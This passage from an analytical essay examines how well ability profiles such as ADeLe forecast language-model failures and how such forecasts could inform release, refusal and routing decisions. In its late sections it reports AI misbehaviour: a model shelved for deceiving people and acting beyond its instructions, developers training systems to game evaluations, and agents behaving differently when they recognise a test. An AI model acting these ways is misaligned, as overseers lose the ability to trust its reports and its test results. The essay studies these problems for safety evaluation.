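Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to the 47 models that had used the least compute, then used them to predict how the other 30 would perform. The predictions were accurate for four tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. The team also registered their forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B. The forecasts were again accurate.

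This is good evidence that average scores are predictable, but a user can't use it to predict which questions a new model will fail. The main test also split models by strength rather than by family, so the training data could include smaller models from the same family as a large model being tested.

The three numbers also depend on which models the researchers analysed. The ADeLe Team point out that such an analysis misses any ability that nearly all models of a generation share or lack, because it produces no differences between them. This is one reason researchers disagree about how many abilities language models have. A new model that gained an ability all its predecessors lacked could surprise a forecaster who relied on the old components.

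Researchers can use ADeLe to study scaling for each ability separately. Zhou and colleagues plotted the 18 abilities against the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, for the Llama and DeepSeek families. On nearly every scale, the largest model scored only slightly higher than the second-largest. Benchmark scores flatten too, but they can't exceed 100%, and wrong reference answers may keep them below it. Ability scores have no such limit, so Zhou and colleagues take their flattening as a sign of real diminishing returns.

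The published average scores show that such flattening can make a forecast too high. A straight line fitted to the four smaller Llama models, relating the log odds of success to the logarithm of model size, predicts that the 405-billion-parameter model will answer 78% of the ADeLe questions correctly. The model answered 68%. The same method predicts 78% for the largest DeepSeek model, which scored 75%. Size is a cruder guide than compute, and the Llama models come from two releases (3.1 and 3.2), so a better forecast may be possible. But a ten-point error in the average is large compared with the one-point calibration error of a predictor trained on the system's own answers.

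A developer could also extrapolate each ability and combine the results with a task's demands to predict individual failures. Errors in the extrapolated abilities would carry over into these predictions. On a curve with a steepness of 1, if the true chance of success is 50%, overestimating an ability by half a level gives a forecast of 62%.

When a new version is the same size as its predecessor, there may be no trend to extrapolate. The simplest forecast is that it will succeed and fail where its predecessor did. This forecast can be hard to improve on, as the study of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour showed.

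### A new family, or new tools and instructions

ADeLe's published experiments don't show whether its forecasts work for an unfamiliar model family. Zhou and colleagues withheld questions, tasks and benchmarks, but they trained each of the 15 random forests on answers from the model it was predicting. They did not withhold any individual model or any of their three model groups (OpenAI, Llama and DeepSeek).

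The *Nature* version doesn't change this, because the prediction tables in its supplement cover the same 15 models as the preprint. Microsoft's article about it mentions GPT-5 as a reasoning model that does better than standard models at logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives no figures for how well anyone predicted GPT-5's failures.

The supplement describes a "universal assessor", but it was also trained on answers from the systems it predicts. It is the single forest, mentioned earlier, trained on all 15 systems' answers, with a label identifying the system that gave each one. It did about as well as the separate forests on familiar tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.838, but was slightly less well calibrated. On new benchmarks, its AUROC for OpenAI's o1 was 0.671, compared with 0.710 for o1's own forest.

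The label lets the forest learn that GPT-4o tends to fail one kind of question and Llama another. An unseen model has no label. A user could enter its predecessor's label, but the forecast would then be for the predecessor. If the forest accepted a blank label, the forecast would reflect some mixture of the known systems. Neither forecast would contain any information about the new model.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that describing each model might work better than labelling it, but leave this to future work. The ability profile is the obvious description to use. The forest could then learn how strengths and demands combine, and apply what it learned to a new system profiled with ADeLe-Light.

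Fifteen systems are probably too few for this. The forest would have more than 240,000 answers to learn from but only 15 profiles. Each profile is unique, so the forest could use it to identify the system. For example, it could learn that systems with a logical reasoning ability between 4.31 and 4.33 fail certain questions, when only one system falls in that range. Training on many more systems would make this shortcut less useful.

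*ModelLens* (2026), a study of how to recommend models for a task, makes the same distinction. Withholding questions or datasets tests a method only on the models it was trained with, so it can't show whether the method would correctly rank a newly released family. The study therefore moved every result from certain recent families into the test set and used models absent from the training data to decide when to stop training. The same design would suit ADeLe, although choosing the best model for a task is easier than estimating the probability that a model will fail.

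New tools or instructions raise a similar problem because they can change a system's behaviour even if the underlying model stays the same. Ruan and colleagues studied two such changes on school-level mathematics problems. The first added worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to the prompt. The second also had the model answer five times and counted only the most common answer. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each method to the results of weaker models and accurately predicted the success rates of stronger ones. They could also use the results of less capable models to predict the overall scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 as agents, although each agent test checked the predictions on only one or two withheld models.

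These forecasts worked because other models had already used the same method or taken the same agent test. A company that gives its model access to a new internal database has no such results. Ge and colleagues' formula for programming agents adds the model's ability to the scaffold's, so it could in principle predict the performance of a new pairing of a known model and a known scaffold. It can't be used for a scaffold that nobody has tested, because that scaffold's ability is unknown. The developer's best option is then usually to run the complete system on at least a small sample of tasks.

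### How far models share their failures

If all models failed on the same questions, developers could forecast a new model's failures without running it. Suppose an old model fails 30% of questions and a new one fails 20%. If their failures are unrelated, the old model fails about 30% of the questions the new one fails. If the new model fails only where the old one did, the old model fails all of them.

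Several results suggest that different models' failures overlap considerably, even across model families. Siska and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that models tend to succeed and fail on the same benchmark questions, partly because they share points of failure. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, questions that were difficult for Llama models also tended to be difficult for Qwen and Nova models. In the self-prediction study described earlier, Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's success rates across subjects closely followed the average of other models.

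*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a single predictor trained on the results of several models. The researchers also tested it on two models absent from its training data, Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, and concluded that such predictors can generalise across families and to stronger models. They found that a model has no noticeable advantage in predicting its own correctness, which also suggests that much of what makes an answer wrong is common to many models. However, such a predictor helps forecast failures before a model is used only if it doesn't need to see the model's answer first.

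The most important ratings in ADeLe's random forests only partly overlap between model families, so a predictor trained on two of the three families might give the wrong weight to some demands in the third. For example, knowledge of natural science ranks fourth for the DeepSeek models but falls outside the top ten for the other two families.

Failures that a new model doesn't share with older ones may also be the most troublesome. Users know from experience that some tasks are hard for AI systems. But if their old model always handled invoices correctly, they may not check the new one's work, and a forecast based on older models would give them no reason to.

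### When a system outgrows the scale

A system can also be hard to predict because it is more capable than any the test was designed for. OpenAI's o1 already answered 84% of the ADeLe questions correctly, and many scales have few of the hardest questions. According to the counts printed with the published curves, eight of the 18 scales have fewer than 100 questions at level 5. Quantitative reasoning has 51, identifying relevant information has 23, and verbal expression has one.

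If a new system answered every question correctly, steep curves that cross 50% at level 8 or at level 17 would fit almost equally well. Two systems of very different ability could also produce identical results. ADeLe-Light doesn't help, since it removes questions without adding any.

Extending the scales to 10+, as proposed, could make a strong system's failures more predictable. Currently, a question slightly above level 5 and one far above it get the same rating, so a random forest can't use that rating to predict which one a strong system is more likely to fail.

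Besides writing new rubrics, someone would have to find or write the questions. At high levels, it also becomes difficult to rate questions by the share of people who can answer them. By the rule of thumb, one person in 100,000 can answer a question at level 6, and one in a billion at level 10, or about eight people alive today. At level 10, the formal version of the rule would require a random sample of ten billion people, more than the world's population. Raters could use other signs of difficulty, such as how long a team of specialists would need, but they would have to show that these fit the existing scale.

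The ratings and grades would also be harder to trust. Neither GPT-4o nor most human raters could solve a level 9 question, and they might not recognise what makes it harder than a level 7 question. It would be easiest to start with questions whose answers a program can check, such as some mathematical problems.

### A test that withholds whole families

A decisive experiment would forecast the answers of entire model families that the predictor had never seen. A small version could use existing data by training a random forest on two of ADeLe's three groups, with ability profiles instead of labels, and predicting the third. But three groups are too few to be decisive, because a method no better than its rival would still have a one-in-eight chance of beating it in all three. ADeLe's OpenAI group also ranges from the old and weak Babbage-002 to o1, so it is hardly a family in the strict sense.

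A full experiment might include 50 systems from ten families, with several sizes and versions of each and many recent reasoning models. The researchers would withhold one family at a time, together with any models trained on its output. Otherwise, information could leak through models such as the DeepSeek systems in ADeLe, which started as Qwen models and were then trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. In a second round, the researchers would train on systems released before a certain date and predict the later ones, as developers have to.

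All the systems would answer ADeLe-Light and a set of new, unpublished questions. The new questions are needed because the existing ones come mostly from public benchmarks of 2024, and later models may have seen the answers in training. Some of the new questions should come from kinds of tasks absent from the predictor's training data, so that the experiment also covers predictions for new systems on new kinds of tasks.

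The researchers would compare five forecasts for each withheld system:

| Forecast | What it uses from the new system |
|---|---|
| Average of known systems on similar questions | Nothing |
| Forest of the most similar known system | Its size, release date and overall score |
| Generic assessor with reference questions | 100 answers |
| Generic assessor with an ability profile | Its answers to ADeLe-Light |
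| The system's own forest | Its answers to ADeLe-Light |

The first forecast shows how much one can predict from shared failures alone. The last is the best developers can do now by running the shorter test, so it is the target for the others. If the fourth forecast matches the last on familiar tasks and beats it on new ones, the profile has helped transfer knowledge between systems. If the third does nearly as well as the fourth, developers can ask thousands fewer questions.

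The researchers should register all five forecasts before running the systems on the new questions. They should report AUROC within each benchmark, and calibration, separately for each system. They should also report results for the questions where the known systems disagree. When nearly all the known systems fail a question, any sensible method will predict failure, so the questions they disagree on better test whether a forecast contains information about the new system.

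Models in one family tend to behave alike, so the researchers should count wins by family rather than by model. If two methods were equally good, one would beat the other in at least nine of ten families only about 1% of the time, and in at least eight about 5% of the time. With six families, five wins would be unconvincing, since chance alone would produce five or more 11% of the time.

Tools and instructions need a separate experiment. Researchers would run each model with several scaffolds, withhold some model-scaffold combinations, and then withhold one scaffold entirely. They would have to use agent tasks, because the single-reply questions in ADeLe give a system little opportunity to use its tools.

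## How predicted failures could inform a release decision

To use predicted failures in a release decision, a developer also needs to know how often each kind of task will come up, how much harm a failure would do, and who or what could do the risky tasks instead.

### A procedure in seven steps

No developer has published a trial of the full procedure below, although several already carry out parts of it.

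1. List the tasks that users are likely to bring and estimate how often each will come up. Records from an earlier system are the best source, and a small supervised trial is the next best.
2. Draw a random sample of these tasks and rate their demands with the rubrics. In a sample of 2,000, a kind of task that makes up 5% of the work will appear about 100 times, which is enough to put its true share between roughly 4% and 6%.
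3. Predict the chance of success on each task in the sample, using a predictor whose calibration someone has checked on similar work.
4. Weight each predicted failure by the harm it would cause.
5. Where the predictions are poor or uncertain, run the system on real examples and have people grade the results.
6. Decide which tasks the system may do and which it should refuse or pass on. Write down in advance what failure rate would reopen the decision.
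7. After release, grade a random sample of the system's work and compare the results with the forecast.

Old records can mislead in the first step because use changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing the sample from the most recent weeks.

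### A worked example

Suppose an online shop is considering an AI assistant for the 100,000 requests it receives from customers each month. The shop has rated a sample of past requests, and the predictor gives these chances of success:

| Kind of request | Requests | Predicted success | Expected failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds and order changes | 80,000 | 0.98 | 1,600 | 23% |
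| Questions about products | 15,000 | 0.85 | 2,250 | 33% |
| Finding a product from a vague description | 5,000 | 0.40 | 3,000 | 44% |
| All requests | 100,000 | 0.93 | 6,850 | 100% |

The vague descriptions make up 5% of the requests but 44% of the expected failures. If the assistant refuses them, 3,850 failures remain in 95,000 requests, and the failure rate falls from 6.9% to 4.1%. The shop also gives up 2,000 requests that the assistant would have handled correctly.

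Suppose the predictor overestimates the chance of success by 0.04 on every request. That adds 4,000 failures to the original 6,850, for a total of 10,850. The failure rate for refunds rises from 2% to 6%, which makes refunds the largest source of failures, at 4,800. Refusing the vague descriptions would still leave 7,650 failures, about twice as many as the shop expected. The predictor's AUROC would be the same with or without the overestimate, so it couldn't be used to detect the problem.

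An error of 0.04 is plausible, since the ADeLe forest's average calibration error on new benchmarks was 0.037. Some of those errors may have been underestimates, which would partly cancel the overestimates, so assuming an error of 0.04 in the same direction on every request is pessimistic but not absurd.

### Weighting failures by harm

A count of failures gives a wrong refund the same weight as an unhelpful product suggestion. Suppose a failure costs the shop $50 for refunds and order changes, and $5 for the other two kinds of request, where the customer usually writes again. The expected loss is then $80,000 for refunds and order changes, $11,250 for product questions and $15,000 for vague descriptions. Refunds and order changes cause 75% of the loss, even though the assistant is best at them. Refusing the vague descriptions would remove only 14% of the loss.

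The shop can compare these losses with the cost of having staff do the work. If *p* is the assistant's chance of success, *L* the loss from a failure and *h* the cost of having a person handle the request, the shop should pass a request to a person when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *h*

This assumes that the person makes no mistakes. If *h* is $2, the assistant needs a success rate of at least 0.96 on refunds (1 − 2/50) but only 0.60 on the other requests (1 − 2/5). Based on the forecast, it should keep the refunds and product questions and pass the vague descriptions to the person.

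If the predictions are 0.04 too high, the true success rate on refunds is 0.94. Failures then cost the shop an average of $3 per refund, while having a person handle the refund would cost $2. The decisions about the other two groups stay the same. The shop should therefore spend most of its testing budget on refunds, even though it expects the lowest failure rate there, because an error of this size would change its decision only for refunds.

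If the assistant succeeds on 98% of 1,000 graded refund requests, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 percentage points either way, so the whole interval is above the 96% limit. At 97%, the interval would include 96% and the test would be inconclusive. Bellibatlu and colleagues include this outcome in their procedure for testing medical systems, which gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. An evaluator who uses only pass and fail may be tempted to count a small, uncertain test as a pass.

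*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, subtracts the expected cost of failures and the costs of computing, retries and human review from a system's benefits. It sets separate limits for harms that have no sensible price, such as leaking customers' home addresses. Bajaj similarly proposes a "failure budget", the largest acceptable number of weighted failures per 1,000 requests. The budget depends on the use, so a company could run the same model under a strict budget for credit decisions and a loose one for searching internal documents.

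Limits on rare harms are hard to check. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 30,000 graded requests without a leak to show that leaks occur in fewer than one in 10,000.

### Refusing or passing on tasks

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues describe refusal as a "safety envelope", meaning that the system works only where its chance of causing harm is confidently below a threshold and rejects everything else. In one of their examples, a data team uses a language model only when a predictor forecasts that its output will be correct. The team has to rate each request as it arrives, which adds cost and delay.

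A threshold that works on familiar requests may not reject unfamiliar ones. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tests models that decide where to send incoming requests. At one threshold, a large hosted model accepted 92% of the requests it was meant to handle and made errors on 4.7% of those. It also accepted 31% of the requests no part of the system was meant to handle. A shop that set its threshold using last year's requests could have the same problem with a new kind of complaint.

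Escalating a task to a person avoids a refusal but takes staff time. Someone who handles the request from scratch can replace the assistant, but someone who only approves its answers may miss the errors. Zhou and colleagues cite research warning that this kind of approval can create a false sense of security.

### Routing tasks to another model

The shop could instead send difficult requests to a larger, stronger model. The benefit is the share of requests sent on, multiplied by the difference between the two models' success rates on those requests. The larger model's success rate on other requests, such as refunds, doesn't matter. If the larger model identifies 70% of the vaguely described products, the overall success rate rises by 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percentage points, which means 1,500 fewer failures.

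Routing a question to another model doesn't help if both models fail on it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) paired a small Qwen3 model with one about 19 times its size, and both failed on roughly 19% of the questions. A router that uses only predictions of the small model's failures will send these questions to the larger model for no benefit, so it needs predictions for both models.

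*RouteAlign* (2026) describes a router of this kind. The router estimates which capabilities a request needs and how difficult it is, then looks up each model's record on past tasks that needed the same capabilities and were similarly difficult. This is close to matching a demand profile with an ability profile, but the purpose is to choose among models already available.

A company that tests many routers and picks the cheapest one that seems good enough will often pick one that was lucky in the test, and so overestimate how well it will perform. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (2026) found that companies following this rule would have deployed a router in 92% of cases, and that in 30% of all cases the router would then have missed its target. Requiring routers to beat the target by 0.05 in the test cut these failures to 6% and still allowed deployment in 88% of cases. A more elaborate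 rule cut them to 0.6%, but the chosen routers cost more than twice as much per request. A developer who tries many refusal thresholds and keeps the one that just meets the failure limit faces the same problem.

Adding a margin also costs money. If the shop subtracts 0.05 from every prediction, the prediction for refunds drops from 0.98 to 0.93, and refunds go to staff. If the original forecast is right, the shop would pay $160,000 to avoid $80,000 in losses, so grading 1,000 refund requests is probably the better investment.

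### Restricting uses or delaying release

Restricting what the assistant can be used for is simpler than judging each request. For example, the shop could offer it only on the page where customers manage their orders. This works well if failures are concentrated in a use that people can recognise, but poorly if hard and easy requests look alike. A ban in the terms of service may not stop anyone, so it helps to withhold the tools or data that a forbidden task requires.

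Limits can also reduce the harm from each failure rather than the number of failures. If the assistant needs approval for anything that could cost the shop more than $20, the required success rate on the remaining refunds falls from 0.96 to 0.90. The assistant would then be worth using for those refunds even if its true success rate were 0.94.

Delaying release makes sense when limiting the system enough to avoid the predicted failures would leave it useless. The shop can do without product searches, but an assistant that can't be trusted with refunds would be of little use, because refunds are 80% of the work. Delay may also be the only responsible choice if the problem is a tendency, such as deception, that could appear in any task.

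### Checking the forecast after release

Suppose the shop releases the assistant without the vague descriptions and grades 2,000 randomly chosen requests. It should find about 81 failures if the forecast was right, and about 161 if every predicted chance of success was 0.04 too high. The shop could decide in advance to suspend the assistant if there are more than 100 failures. If the forecast was right, this would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

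Failures can rise even if the forecasts were right, because customers may have started bringing harder requests. The shop can check whether this happened by rating the demands of the graded requests. If the mix of requests has changed but each kind still succeeds as often as predicted, the shop needs to revise only the estimates from the first step.

Refused requests produce no results, so the shop would never discover that the assistant had become good at them. The shop could have the assistant draft answers to a few hundred requests that staff are handling anyway, and compare its drafts with the staff's answers.

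### What developers do now

Anthropic's guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists three decisions that safety tests inform: whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards accompany it, and what further safety training and research should focus on. It warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic distinguishes tests of specific capabilities from safety tests, which measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be.

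OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds safeguards such as confining models to isolated environments during research and blocking harmful actions.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra,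 especially at working without human help.

An ability profile would probably not have led to this decision. If the model was as capable as expected, its profile would have looked better than its predecessor's. The ADeLe scales rate how hard a question is, and none of them measures whether a model deceives people or stays within its instructions.

Developers' policies on severe risks don't rely on profiles of this kind either. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, covers catastrophic risks, so an assistant that often gets refunds wrong is outside its scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The limitations it lists include the possibility that capabilities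 and propensities change suddenly as models grow.

Outside evaluators are gaining influence over such judgements. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has begun to receive access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces similar work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. A forecast of failure rates registered before release would suit this approach because an evaluator with access to the records could check it.

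There is no public sign that any developer, evaluator or regulator uses ability profiles to decide on releases. Microsoft says only that ADeLe could be used for policymaking and security auditing.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a forecast. Providers of systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance, and monitor it afterwards. The Act doesn't specify the thresholds.

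These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Separate rules require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce systemic risks, but set no minimum accuracy. The shop's assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

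The United States has no general federal law setting an accuracy standard for AI systems before release. Some fields have their own rules, and Bellibatlu and colleagues describe several for medicine. One requires software that supports clinical decisions to show clinicians its inputs, its logic and how well it performs for different patient groups. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework applies more broadly and calls for quantitative evidence, but it is voluntary and prescribes no metrics or thresholds.

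A provider could use a calibrated forecast to help choose and justify the thresholds that the AI Act requires, although these rules do not require a forecast. A forecast based on exam questions would be weak evidence about how a system that screens job applicants would perform.

### False assurance

A profile may make a system look safer than it is. A chart of eighteen scores looks like the result of thorough testing, even if some scores, such as the one for social cognition, are based on few questions. A manager under pressure to release the system may skip other tests because the scores are high, even though they provide no information about deception and very little about rare failures.

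Supporters can answer that companies already release systems based on average scores, which leave out even more. A profile at least shows where a system is weak, which is a good reason to prefer it to an average, but managers may still not read it carefully.

A stricter response is to let a low predicted chance of success justify a restriction or an extra test, but never let a high one cancel a test of tasks where failure would be serious. In the shop example, this rule would have protected the refunds, but it also gives up much of the savings expected from prediction.

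### Training to the scales

If release depended on a profile, developers would have a reason to improve the profile instead of the system. ADeLe's rubrics are public, and its questions come from public benchmarks. A developer could have a language model write thousands of similar questions for each rubric level and train the system on them. Anthropic notes in its guidance that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

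ADeLe is better protected than most benchmarks against systems that have trained on its questions, because evaluators can write new questions, keep them secret and rate them on the same scales. If a system got 75% of the public chemistry questions at level 4 right but only 55% of the secret ones at that level, evaluators would have good reason to suspect that it had trained on the public ones.

Secret questions solve only part of the problem. A system might get better at all short questions with a single right answer, including secret ones, without getting any better at sorting out a customer's order. Its measured abilities and its predicted success on refunds would rise, but it would handle refunds no better than before, and only grading its work on refunds would reveal this.

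### Testing the intended tasks directly

The shop could skip the rubrics and run the assistant on 1,000 random past requests. This would measure the overall failure rate to within about 1.6 percentage points, including failures caused by misread formats, bad guesses and other problems that no scale covers. Williams and colleagues' simulated deployment is a direct test of this kind, and unlike ADeLe, it has been compared with results after release.

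One reply is that refusal and routing require a forecast for each task, while a direct test gives only a failure rate for a group of tasks. A random sample of 1,000 requests would also contain only about 50 vague descriptions, so their failure rate would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

Another reply is that some tasks are unsafe to test. Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. But they made progress on this problem by having a second language model imitate the responses of tools. A third model then compared a real conversation with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. At first, it wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, this rose to 49.5%,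 close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Direct tests can also give misleading results because systems behave differently in them. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did the right thing less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was false.

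This does not favour profiles, however, because they are also based on test results. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it recognised at least 98.9% of the conversations from conventional tests, including a set of mathematics questions that resembles the ADeLe material, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It classified simulated deployments as tests at rates much closer to the rate for real conversations, so a direct test with real requests has the advantage here.

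A stronger reason to use profiles is that they can reduce the number of direct tests needed. Suppose the shop uses its forecasts to divide the requests into the three groups, grades a random sample from each, and weights the results by group size. If the forecasts are right, the best way to divide 1,000 tests is to grade about 590 refunds, 280 product questions and 130 vague descriptions. The margin of error for the overall failure rate would then be 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a simple random sample of 1,000 requests. The shop could match the simple random sample's precision by grading only about 570 requests. Wrong forecasts would make this method less efficient but would not bias the result, since the failure rates come from graded requests.

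Anyone can tell a refund from a product question, so the shop in this example can form its groups without a profile. Forecasts would help more if they could pick out difficult refunds, such as one for an order paid partly with a gift card. To do that, a predictor must separate successes from failures within one kind of task, and Zhou and colleagues' published averages don't show how well theirs does this.
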